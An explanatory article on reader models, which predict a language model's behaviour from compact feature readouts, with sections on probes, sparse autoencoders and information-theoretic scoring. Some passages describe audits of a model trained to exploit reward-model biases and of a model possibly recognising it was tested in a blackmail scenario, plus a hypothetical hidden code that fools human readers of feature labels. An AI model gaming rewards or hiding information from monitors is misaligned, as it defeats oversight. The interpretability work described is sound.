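# Reader models: measuring how much of a language model's behaviour can be recovered from compact feature readouts

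## What a reader model is

A reader model is a model trained to predict what a language model will do from only a short summary of the language model's internal state. The summary might list the sixteen strongest features at each word of a prompt. The reader might predict the language model's next word, its answer to a multiple-choice question, or whether it will refuse a request. Researchers then test the reader on cases it was not trained on and use its score to measure how much information the summary contains about the language model's behaviour.

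The method belongs to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Nobody can follow a network's raw internal state, so people who audit language models, and the software tools that audit for them, work from a reduced version. The method is needed because that version can leave out important information.

### From prompt to prediction

The target model is the language model under study. It takes in a prompt as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token. These lists are its activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the main sequence of these lists as a shared channel, in which each layer reads the current list, computes something from it and adds the result back.

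One number from such a list rarely means much by itself, because a single neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions in the activations, which are weighted combinations of the numbers, chosen so that the total rises when some concept is present. Such a direction is called a feature, and its strength at a given token is a single number. Barez and colleagues reserve the word for structures that also change the model's behaviour when someone strengthens or weakens them. A looser definition suits reader models better, because researchers often don't yet know whether the target model uses a direction.

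The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network with two halves. Its encoder turns an activation vector *h* into a much longer list *z* of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation *ĥ* of the original vector from that list. In the standard form, training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where the left-hand term penalises a poor copy, the right-hand term penalises the total strength of the features, and λ sets the balance between them. A common variant drops the penalty and simply keeps the *k* largest strengths at each token. Nobody tells the autoencoder what its features should stand for. Someone, or more often another language model, has to look afterwards at the texts that activate each feature and write a label for it.

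The compact readout is the short record of these strengths that the reader receives. The reader uses it to make a prediction, and training compares that prediction with a behaviour label. Researchers get the label by running the target model and recording what it did, whether or not it was right. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) note in *Predictive Concept Decoders* that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Meta, often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, so a good reader of that model predicts the wrong answer.

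The target model's weights stay frozen throughout, because otherwise the thing being measured would change during the measurement. The sparse autoencoder is usually trained beforehand and then frozen too, so only the reader learns from the pairs of readout and label. Some designs differ; Huang and colleagues, for example, train the feature encoder and the reader together on web text, then freeze the encoder while they teach the reader to answer questions. In both arrangements, the reader receives neither the full activations nor the prompt that produced them, because with them it could score well without using the readout.

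### A reader with four features

An invented case makes this concrete. Suppose an autoencoder has yielded features for explosives, step-by-step instructions, legal liability and fiction, and the readout is the strength of each at the last token of the prompt. The reader is a logistic regression, about the simplest there is. It adds up the four strengths with a weight on each and squeezes the sum *s* into a probability of refusal, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). After training, the sum is

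*s* = −4 + 0.8 × explosives + 0.3 × instructions + 0.5 × liability − 0.6 × fiction

| Prompt asks for | Explosives | Instructions | Liability | Fiction | *s* | Predicted chance of refusal | Target model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps for building a bomb | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3.5 | 97% | refuses |
| A bread recipe | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | 8% | complies |
| A thriller scene with a bomb in it | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | −3.3 | 4% | complies |
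| A stranger's home address | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −3.7 | 2% | refuses |

The reader mispredicts the target model's response to the request for a stranger's address, and more training would not help much. The target model refuses that request but would answer one for a bakery's opening hours, and both requests might well produce the same four numbers. The readout omits whatever caused the refusal, so no reader can tell the two requests apart.

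To find the weights, a researcher might run the target model on 1,000 prompts, record each refusal, and fit the five numbers in the formula to 800 of the cases. The remaining 200 are the held-out data, and a reader that predicts 180 of them correctly scores 90 per cent. Its accuracy on the 800 would be weak evidence, because a flexible enough reader can memorise them. The score also depends on how the researcher chose the 200. If they are rewordings of training prompts, the test is easy. Huang and colleagues made the test harder by training their reader on questions about 78 attributes of a user, such as employment and marital status, and testing it on two others, gender and age.

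### Why anyone measures this

Compact readouts are of interest because they are much smaller than the activations they come from. Each activation vector in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 4,096 entries, so a passage of 16 tokens produces 65,536 numbers at one layer alone. The readout that Huang and colleagues use keeps 16 active features per token from a dictionary of 32,768, or 256 entries for the same passage. A patient person can go through 256 labelled entries, and can also trace an odd prediction by the reader model back to a handful of features and look at each.

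Auditors already act on summaries like these. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that produces summaries as short pieces of English text. Anthropic used it while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model had answered an English prompt in Russian, and the summaries indicated that it was fixated on the idea that the user was a native Russian speaker. This led the team to malformed training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. However, the method's summaries sometimes contain plainly false claims about the prompt, and one successful audit doesn't show how often they omit information an auditor needs. Estimating that requires a measurement over many cases, and a reader's held-out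 score is a candidate.

### Prediction, use and understanding

A good reader score is direct evidence only that the readout predicts what the target model does. People tend to infer more from it, but whether the target model uses those features and whether a person can understand them are separate questions.

A classifier can predict a property from a model's activations even when the model does not use that property. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this to the method. Researchers train the original model, then train a separate classifier on its activations, and nothing in this procedure connects what the classifier finds to what the model uses. He cites an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who built training data in which some property of the sentences never varied. Tracking it could not help a model with its task, yet a classifier could still learn to read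 the property from the activations. The problem is smaller for a reader model, because the label is the target model's own behaviour, but a feature can still accompany a behaviour without producing it. Showing that the model uses a feature requires changing the feature and observing the output.

Huang and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which refused them, typically citing the user's safety. They then asked their reader whether the model was more concerned about the user or itself. The answers mentioned legal liability about half the time, and in 48 of the 50 cases a feature with a legal-sounding label was among the strongest. They take this agreement between the answers and the features as evidence that legal concerns are present in the activations, but concede that it is hard to construct an experiment on why a refusal happened. Their caution is right, because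 a legal feature would probably be active on a request for bomb-making instructions whether or not it had anything to do with the refusal.

That feature's label also shows how unreliable human understanding of a feature can be. It begins "tokens like '.' and mentions of legal or formal contexts" and also covers references to future events. In another of their examples, the target model has assumed that a user who asks about hormonal imbalances is male, and the labels of the relevant features are about the names Jeff and Luis, neither of which appears in the conversation. A reader model can still use such a feature, because it only needs a value that rises when the target model assumes the user is male, but a person who relies on the label learns nothing useful or is misled.

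A better readout doesn't automatically pack concepts into fewer features, either. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares one matched pair of autoencoders on a small model: an ordinary one and one designed to preserve what can be read out of the activations. Across 60 families of concepts, probes limited to five features scored about 0.004 lower on the new design, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference is tiny and comes from one pair, but it is enough to show that the improvement isn't automatic.

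Readable text has the opposite weakness, which is that it can be easy to understand but wrong. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) give a hypothetical example in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, where the source sentence says that Carl Reiner hosted the Directors Guild of America Awards of 2002, and a fluent summary of its activations names the wrong host.

### What the parts go by elsewhere

"Reader model" is not a standard term. The closest published use is in *ReconSpan* (2026), which compresses text into a shorter sequence of vectors and trains a separate language model, the reader, to predict text from those vectors alone. A reader built on Llama-3-8B sorted news articles into four topics with 74.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 24.5 per cent when it received another article's vectors. It correctly predicted the last word of a passage only 10.0 per cent of the time. A different method,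 which turned the compressed chunks back into text before predicting, reached 72.5 per cent, so the vectors must have kept a good deal of information that this reader could not use.

Other papers use the word "reader" differently. In *PoC* (2026), a paper on shortening prompts, the reader is an off-the-shelf language model that answers from the shortened text, and no activations are involved. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) concerns models that run the same layers several times, and there the reader is whatever decodes the model's state after each pass. The paper treats this reader as a measuring instrument, which must score perfectly on a simulated model with known correct states before its results can be trusted. Builders of reader models could usefully run the same kind of test.

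"Verbalizer" and "decoder" are more confusing, because each names different parts of the chain in different papers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use "activation verbalizer" for the model that produces the summary. Barez and colleagues use "verbaliser" for a model that answers questions about activations, which makes it a reader. "Decoder" means the reader in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, but in an ordinary sparse autoencoder it means the half that reconstructs the activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, define activation oracles as language models trained to answer arbitrary questions about activations. These are readers without a compact readout, which creates a problem that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns about, because an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that.

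Zhao and colleagues separate reading an activation from answering questions about it. Their "inverter" turns the activation into text without access to the questions, and a frozen "interpreter" then answers them from the text alone. They point out that when one model does both and gives a wrong answer, nobody can tell whether the information was missing from the readout or lost in the answering. Their questions are about the source text rather than the target model's behaviour, but the argument also applies to questions about behaviour.

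| Source | Target model | Compact readout | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belinkov | original model | none (full representations) | probing classifier |
| Karvonen and colleagues | target model | none (full activations) | activation oracle |
| Huang and colleagues | subject model | sparse concepts from an encoder | decoder |
| Zhao and colleagues | donor model | text from an inverter | interpreter |
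| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | target LLM | explanation from an activation verbalizer | activation reconstructor (predicts activations, not behaviour) |
| *ReconSpan* | text encoder | latent tokens | reader |

### From probes to trained decoders

"Probe" is the oldest of these names. Belinkov traces the approach to two 2015 papers, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on word embeddings (one fixed vector per word) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied linear classifiers to the layers of a network and found that the classes were easier to separate in deeper layers. Many papers followed, mostly between 2016 and 2019, on whether properties of the input, such as parts of speech and sentence length, could be recovered from a layer's activations. A reader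 model has the same form as a probe but predicts the target model's own output.

Two developments in 2024 made the present versions possible. Sparse autoencoders began to work on models with billions of parameters, and Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, which fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about activations in plain English. In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues extended the training to about a million varied examples. They tested the resulting oracle on activations from models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle identified the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. The same month, Huang and colleagues put a sparse list of features between the activations and a language-model reader. Theirs is the published system closest to the chain described above.

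The change from linear probes to language models has made scores harder to interpret. A linear probe has no prior knowledge and can learn only a weighted sum of the activations. A language model already has knowledge from its own training, so it might have guessed some of its correct predictions without the activations.

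## What a reader score estimates

A reader that predicts 90 per cent of held-out cases correctly may have learned a lot from the readout or nothing. If the target model complies with 90 per cent of prompts, a reader that ignores the readout and always predicts compliance does just as well. A more informative measure is how much of the initial uncertainty about the behaviour the readout removes.

### Uncertainty in bits

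Suppose a forecaster gives an event the probability *q* and the event happens. The forecaster's surprise is −log₂ *q* bits, which comes to 0 for a certainty, 1 for a coin toss and about 6.6 for something with a 1 per cent chance. The entropy of a behaviour *Y* is the average surprise of a forecaster who knows how often each behaviour occurs and nothing else:

*H*(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

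If the target model in the invented refusal case refuses 40 per cent of prompts, the entropy is 0.4 × 1.322 + 0.6 × 0.737 = 0.971 bits, slightly less than the 1 bit of a fair coin toss.

Cross-entropy, −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *q*(*y*), is the average surprise of a forecaster whose probabilities *q* may be wrong, and it is never lower than the entropy. A reader's log-loss on held-out data estimates a cross-entropy by averaging the surprise, in bits, of what the target model actually did in each case, given the probability the reader assigned to it. If the reader in the invented case has a held-out loss of 0.55 bits, it has recovered 0.971 − 0.55 = 0.42 bits, or 43 per cent of the original uncertainty.

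The quantity behind this subtraction is mutual information,

*I*(*Y*;*Z*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*Z*)

where *Z* is the readout and *H*(*Y*|*Z*) is the uncertainty left for an ideal forecaster, who sees the readout and knows exactly how often each behaviour follows it.

### What accuracy hides

Three readers can each get 90 per cent of the refusal cases right and still recover very different amounts of the model's behaviour. In this hypothetical comparison, each reader assigns the same confidence to all of its own predictions.

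| Confidence in each prediction | Accuracy | Held-out loss (bits) | Recovered (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 97.1% | 90% | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 1.00 | −0.03 |

The most confident reader scores slightly worse than a forecaster that always predicts 40 per cent, because it is penalised about 10 bits for each mistake.

Conversely, a reader can recover information without becoming more accurate. Suppose the target model refuses 8 of 200 prompts on harmless topics and 392 of 800 other prompts. A reader that can tell only which group a prompt belongs to recovers 0.12 bits. But refusal is the less likely outcome in both groups, so the reader always predicts compliance and is right 60 per cent of the time, the same as without the readout.

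Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, found a gap between the information a model recovers and its accuracy. They trained four language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with ten passes through the training data. By the tenth pass, the information recovered on the test set was at its lowest for all four models, though accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak. The models assigned lower probability to the right answers well before they started predicting wrong ones.

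### Why the score is a lower bound

Write *p*(*y*|*z*) for the true probability of behaviour *y* given readout *z*, and *q*(*y*|*z*) for the reader's. Multiplying and dividing by *p* inside the logarithm splits the reader's expected loss in two:

E[−log₂ *q*(*Y*|*Z*)] = E[−log₂ *p*(*Y*|*Z*)] + E[log₂ (*p*(*Y*|*Z*) / *q*(*Y*|*Z*))]

The first term on the right is *H*(*Y*|*Z*). The other is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the reader's probabilities are from the true ones, which is zero when they match and positive otherwise. Subtracting both sides from *H*(*Y*) gives

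*H*(*Y*) − expected loss = *I*(*Y*;*Z*) − reader error ≤ *I*(*Y*;*Z*)

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) derives the bound for probes. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) credits Zhu and Rudzicz with the same three-part split of a probe's loss. A score of 0.42 bits could come from a perfect reader of a readout that contains 0.42 bits, or from a poor reader of one that contains 0.9 bits.

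Reader error can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Pimentel and colleagues used a probe to predict parts of speech from the word vectors of BERT, an early language model whose vectors depend on the whole sentence, and from those of fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. They argue that BERT's vectors should determine the word, and so must hold at least as much information as fastText's. But for Basque, the probe left 0.36 of 3.17 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech with BERT's vectors, compared with 0.29 with fastText's. By their argument, the probe must have been further from ideal on BERT's vectors.

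### Conditions for the bound

The derivation assumes the reader is fixed before the test cases are drawn, so the bound does not hold if the reader is scored on its own training cases. A reader that had memorised those cases would appear to recover all 0.971 bits from them, even if the readout were just a random serial number for each prompt.

The researcher also has to compute the entropy on the same cases as the loss. Suppose the held-out prompts come from a new topic where the target model refuses only 10 per cent of requests. The entropy is then 0.469 bits, so a reader with a loss of 0.469 has recovered nothing. Subtracting its loss from the old figure of 0.971 would wrongly give it a score of half a bit. With the correct entropy, the bound still holds on the new topic, whatever data the reader was trained on.

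Sampling error matters more than people might expect. If no single case can cost the reader more than *F* bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average over *N* independent cases lies within

*F* √(ln(2/δ) / 2*N*)

of the true expected loss, as McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, set out. Capping the loss at 6 bits, by never letting the reader give an outcome less than a 1-in-64 chance, yields a 95 per cent margin of 0.58 bits for 200 cases and 0.08 for 10,000. This is a worst-case guarantee. The usual standard error gives the reader with 97.1 per cent confidence a margin of about 0.21 bits on 200 cases, which is still half its score. The refusal rate is uncertain too: a sample of 200 would put it between roughly 33 and 47 per cent, and the entropy between 0.92 and 1.00.

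Choosing the best reader by its test-set score biases that score upwards, because the choice partly rewards luck. Pimentel and colleagues avoided this by training 50 probes for each estimate, picking the one with the lowest validation loss, and only then measuring its loss on the test set. If 50 equally good readers had independent measurement errors as large as the one above, the highest-scoring reader would look about 0.24 bits better than it was. Readers tested on the same prompts tend to have similar errors, so the real bias is usually smaller.

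Finally, the estimate requires *H*(*Y*), the entropy of the behaviour. For a yes-or-no behaviour such as refusal, this can be calculated from the refusal rate. For a paragraph of text, nobody can count how often each possible paragraph occurs, so researchers estimate the entropy from another model's loss. That loss exceeds the true entropy by the model's own error, so subtracting the reader's loss from it no longer gives a guaranteed lower bound. McAllester and Stratos prove that, without assumptions about the data, no method can reliably certify more than about 2 ln *N* + 5 nats of mutual information from *N* samples (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For 10,000 samples the limit is about 34 bits, which is ample for refusals but may be too low for long replies. McAllester and Stratos still recommend subtracting one model's loss from another's because it works well in practice. In one test, it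 gave 104.2 nats when the true value was 106.3.

### What processing cannot add

The data-processing inequality states that computing something from data can't increase the information the data hold about anything else. The target model computes its activations from its input, and the researcher computes the readout from the activations, so

*I*(*Y*; readout) ≤ *I*(*Y*; activations) ≤ *I*(*Y*; full input)

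The best possible reader of the activations can't do worse than the best possible reader of the readout, because it can compute the readout from the activations and then make the same predictions. For the same reason, the best possible reader of the input can't do worse than the best possible reader of the activations, provided that the input includes any words of the reply that the target model has already produced.

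The inequality requires that all of the summary's information about the target model's behaviour come from the activations. A summary written by someone who already knew whether the model refused could hold more information about the refusal than the activations did. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) uses the inequality to set an upper limit on probe scores, since no predictor given only a model's internal state can beat the best predictor given the whole input.

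### Information a limited reader can use

Mutual information assumes an ideal forecaster, with unlimited computation. No actual reader is like that. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the limit into the definition. Let *V* be the reader class. For a reader *f* in *V*, write *f*[*z*] for the probabilities it gives after seeing the readout *z*, and *f*[∅] for those it gives when its input is empty. Then

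*H*_V(*Y*) = inf over *f* in *V* of E[−log₂ *f*[∅](*Y*)]

*H*_V(*Y*|*Z*) = inf over *f* in *V* of E[−log₂ *f*[*Z*](*Y*)]

*I*_V(*Z*→*Y*) = *H*_V(*Y*) − *H*_V(*Y*|*Z*)

where "inf" means the lowest loss that readers in the class can reach or approach. The result is predictive V-information: the number of bits about the behaviour that the best reader in the class can get from the readout. Xu and colleagues require that a reader always has the option of ignoring its input, which keeps the quantity from going negative. If the class contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information.

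To estimate it, Ethayarajh and colleagues train one model on the real inputs and another on empty ones, then subtract their losses on held-out data. In the refusal example, the model with empty inputs would learn only that 40 per cent of prompts end in refusal. Training rarely finds the best reader in a class, so the expected score is at most *I*_V(*Z*→*Y*). This is at most *I*(*Y*;*Z*) if the class can match the overall frequencies of the behaviour. A measured score can still fall below zero. McAllester and Stratos estimated 54.7 bits of shared information between English sentences and their German translations, and −2.6 bits after shuffling the pairs.

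Usable information can be much less than the total, as in this invented example. Suppose a readout has two independent features, A and B, each on half the time. The target model refuses exactly when one is on and the other is off (exclusive-or).

| A | B | Target model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | complies |
| 0 | 1 | refuses |
| 1 | 0 | refuses |
| 1 | 1 | complies |

The behaviour has an entropy of 1 bit and the two features determine it completely, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear reader, which computes *s* = *w*₁A + *w*₂B + *c* and turns *s* into a probability of refusal, recovers none of it. The average *s* is *c* + (*w*₁ + *w*₂)/2 over the two rows that end in refusal, and the same over the other two. Log-loss is convex in *s*, so replacing each row's *s* with this average can't increase the average loss. The reader therefore can't do better than give every row the same *s*.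 Refusals and compliances are equally common, so the best such value is 0, which gives a 50 per cent chance of refusal every time, a loss of 1 bit and a recovery of 0.

Accuracy is also misleading here. A linear reader that predicts refusal whenever either feature is on gets three of the four rows right, so it can be 75 per cent accurate and still recover zero bits.

A two-layer reader can recover the full bit. One hidden unit computes A + B, and another computes A + B − 1 but outputs 0 when that is negative. The first unit's value minus twice the second's is 1 when exactly one feature is on and 0 otherwise. The output layer can turn this into a probability arbitrarily close to the correct 0 or 1, so the loss approaches 0.

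Suppose someone adds a third feature to the readout, which is on when exactly one of A and B is on. The mutual information is still 1 bit, because anyone could have computed the new feature from the old ones, but the information a linear reader can use rises from 0 bits to 1. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which a highly nonlinear encoding can hold a lot of information but little that a restricted reader can use. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption, which leaves the mutual information with the message's meaning unchanged but makes a large difference to any realistic reader.

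They describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality, but *Data Checklist* (2024) correctly disagrees. The inequality concerns mutual information, which hasn't increased; processing has only made existing information easier to use. Likewise, a linear reader may well score higher on a sparse autoencoder's features than on the raw activations they came from, because the encoder is nonlinear. That would show that the encoder had made information easier for the reader to use, but it couldn't show that the features contained information missing from the activations.

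The choice of reader changes the score even when the activations are held fixed. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) fits a linear probe to predict a chosen next token from each layer, and compares the probe's log-loss with that of the model's own unembedding, the fixed final step that turns activations into next-token probabilities. Where the probe's loss is lower, the paper infers that the layer holds information the model's output doesn't yet fully express.

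### Presence or ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues use the data-processing inequality to argue that a model's activations contain exactly as much information about any property as the input sentence does. They assume that no two sentences produce the same activations, which is very likely when activations are long lists of real numbers. One could then, in principle, recover the sentence from its activations. Measuring how much information is present would therefore reveal something about language but nothing about the model. On this view, a researcher who wants to know what is present should always use the most powerful probe available, because it gives the tightest bound. A researcher who deliberately restricts the probe is measuring how easy the information is to extract.

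This argument may apply even to a compact readout. It doesn't apply to the four-feature readout in the refusal example, because different prompts can share the same four numbers. But a more realistic readout might choose 16 features from a dictionary of 32,768, which allows about 2¹⁹⁶ combinations at each token, even ignoring the features' strengths. A vocabulary of about 128,000 has only about 2¹⁷ tokens to distinguish. Such a readout therefore has ample room to identify the whole prompt, and if it does, an ideal reader would find as much in it as in the prompt itself.

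Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the mathematics but reject mutual information as the quantity to estimate. They imagine a representation that assigns each sentence its own arbitrary integer, which has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors do but is plainly less useful. They argue that a probe should measure the information available to a stated class of functions, and that choosing the class amounts to a hypothesis about how the representation encodes the property. They also define a conditional version, which counts only what a representation adds to a baseline. They want researchers to choose the class for reasons outside the theory. For instance, an auditor who plans to run a linear monitor on the readout has a good reason to measure what linear readers recover.

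It seems right to score a readout by what a limited reader can recover from it. People build compact readouts so that someone with limited time and tools can use them, and a readout that only an unlimited reader could decode would fail at that, however much information it held. But a score means little unless the reader class is reported with it, which is one reason to score the same readout with readers of several capacities.

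Pimentel and colleagues had called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction, which they said nobody had attempted, except possibly Xu and colleagues. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) then proposed one. V-information assumes the best reader in the class, so it ignores how much training data a reader needs. Pimentel and Cotterell instead measure how much a reader can extract after learning from a fixed amount of data. Their measure converges to V-information as the data grow without limit. With very little data, their probe overfitted BERT's long vectors and did worse than a simple guess based on how common each label was. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations, so the total reflects the effort of extraction as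 well as the quality of the predictions.

The reader class is harder to specify when the reader is a language model. "Linear functions of the readout" is exact, but "whatever fine-tuning can make of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct" depends on the starting weights and the training method. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) estimate usable information with that model in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*. They note that training isn't guaranteed to find the best reader in so large a class, so they have to assume that it did. Two teams that score the same readout with the same base model could therefore report different numbers of bits just because one trained its reader better.

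## Choosing the compact readout

A reader can recover only what the readout keeps, so the readout's design limits the score before training starts. The researcher discards some information with each choice: which layer and tokens to read, what kind of feature to use, how many features to keep, whether to record their strengths, and how to combine tokens.

### Layer and tokens

Huang et al. and Fraser-Taliente et al. both read a single layer. This leaves out anything the target model computes later and can miss information that was easier to read in earlier layers. Fraser-Taliente et al. saw the second problem in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to write replies that reward models, the systems that grade a model's replies during training, would score highly. The training data included invented documents about what reward models favour, such as chocolate in recipes.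 Descriptions of activations from just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models. Descriptions from two-thirds of the way through often mentioned the individual habits but not reward models.

Depth also matters if the readout covers only one token. In the earliest layers, a token's activations hold little beyond the token itself, and attention adds information from other tokens layer by layer. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, traced this in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. The prompts had the form "When Mary and Tom went to the [place], Tom gave a [object] to", where the right next word is "Mary". Munigety copied activations from one prompt into another with different names, one layer and token at a time, and checked whether the model's answer changed. The last token's activations determined the answer only in the final two layers, so a readout of that token from an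 early layer would have missed it.

The last token of the prompt is the natural place to take the readout for a one-word answer, but a long reply has no such obvious place. To find out whether Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised that it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens of each reply and flagged the reply if any description mentioned an evaluation. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, this method flagged fewer replies than reading them for open statements of suspicion. The replies ran to thousands of tokens, and the statements took up a small part of them. If the relevant stretch is 1 per cent of a reply, 50 random tokens miss it 61 per cent of the time. Sampling more tokens might not have helped, though, because even the descriptions of tokens next to the statements didn't mention an evaluation.

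### Kinds of readout

**Sparse autoencoder features.** The encoder computes each feature's strength as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and the readout keeps the *k* largest. The readout loses whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and it has no entry for a concept without its own feature. In the reward-model audit, an autoencoder trained on general text had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for reward-model bias itself. Access to the autoencoder didn't reliably help the AI agents that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to investigate the model.

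The encoder may still make information easier for a simple reader to use, so comparing the features with raw activations requires an experiment. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) addresses its title question with sparse probing on a large collection of datasets. Anyone who builds a reader on these features should also fit the same reader to the raw activations.

Huang and colleagues train the encoder together with the reader, so the encoder learns features that help with prediction and may drop information that isn't needed to answer any of the training questions.

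One option is to keep the target model's highest few **output logits**, the scores its last layer gives to possible next tokens before they are converted into probabilities. Getting this readout requires no training, but it is useless for studying the next token itself, since the highest logit already reveals the model's most likely choice. It could help predict later behaviour, such as whether a reply that starts politely ends in a refusal.

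**Tuned-lens projections.** The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's final unembedding step to an earlier layer's activations. Belrose and colleagues refined it in 2023 as the tuned lens, which first puts the activations through a linear map and shift trained to bring the result close to the model's final prediction. Recording the score of one token, such as "Yes", at every layer gives a trajectory across the model's whole depth. This trajectory keeps only what shows up in the scores of the chosen tokens.

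**Written descriptions.** A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses a passage of English instead of a list of features. It has two halves, both of which start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation vector takes the place of one token's embedding, and it writes a description. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one under study, reads the description, and a learned map turns its activations at the last token into a guess at the original vector. Training minimises

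*L* = E‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

where *h* is the activation vector scaled to length 1, *z* is a description sampled from the verbalizer and AR(*z*) is the reconstructor's guess. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer influences the error only through the words it samples, so it learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to closer guesses.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, 1 − *L*/E‖*h* − *h̄*‖², where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Untrained copies of the target model score poorly because the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The team therefore first trains the verbalizer and reconstructor on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text, which typically raises the score to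 between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions thus lose 20 to 40 per cent of the variance, and variance is an uncertain measure of how much important information they keep. As reinforcement learning improved the reconstruction for Opus 4.6, the descriptions' score on a classification test rose only from 83 to 86 per cent. The descriptions also sometimes quote the prompt word for word, so a reader could predict behaviour from the prompt instead of from the model's internal state. They can't copy all of it, because they are limited to 500 tokens and the team trained on longer passages. They are also slow to produce, because the verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for every activation. The team therefore finds it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

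### The size of a readout

Choosing 16 features from a dictionary of 32,768 takes 15 bits per feature, or 240 bits. Their order doesn't matter, which saves log₂(16!), or about 44 bits, and leaves 196. Storing 4,096 activations at 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits, so the readout is about 335 times smaller. The table gives the same calculation for other readouts of one token, for a model with 32 layers and a vocabulary of 128,000. It assumes 16 bits per number unless otherwise noted.

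| Readout | Most it can hold (bits) |
|---|---|
| Full activations at one layer | 65,536 |
| 16 features, on or off | 196 |
| 16 features with 8-bit strengths | 324 |
| 20 highest logits, with their tokens | 598 |
| Tuned-lens trajectories of two tokens | 1,024 |
| Description of 500 tokens | about 8,500 |

These figures are upper limits. A readout reaches 196 bits only if every set of 16 features is equally common, but some features are active far more often than others. English text falls even further short of its limit, since most strings of 500 tokens are gibberish. The ordering is still a useful warning that a readout can be easy to read without being small.

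A yes-or-no behaviour such as refusal needs at most one bit, so in principle a single feature could be enough to predict it. The remaining capacity could hold a detailed record of the prompt or a code that no person could read. For example, if an encoder and a reader are trained together only to predict behaviour, an even value for the strength of a cooking feature could come to mean refusal and an odd value compliance. The reader would score perfectly, but a person reading the feature's label would see only "cooking". Training an autoencoder beforehand, only to reconstruct activations, does not reward a code made for the reader. But its features can still carry a great deal of information about the prompt, and so can a few dozen output logits.

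### What a small readout can reveal

An ideal compact readout would keep everything relevant to the behaviour and nothing else. Tishby and colleagues formalised this goal in 2000 as the information bottleneck. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study how much irrelevant information remains as a model narrows down to an answer.

The study used three models that take images as well as text: Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B. Each model received an image and the question "Is there a (category) in the image? Reply in one word". Some images came from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with three to ten simple objects, and others were photographs from MSCOCO. The models also received copies of the images with increasing amounts of noise, which tended to turn a "Yes" into a "No".

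For the first token of each answer, they recorded the activations at every layer, the tuned-lens trajectories and various numbers of final logits. They trained linear probes on these to recover facts about the image. They kept all questions about an image and its noisy versions in the same data split, so no probe was tested on an image it had trained on. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B on the CLEVR scenes. Colour and size refer to the object in the question, and the last column gives the average error in the predicted number of other objects.

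| Readout | Noise level (squared error) | Colour (accuracy) | Size (accuracy) | Other objects (error in count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.00 | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Activations, best layer | 0.01 | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
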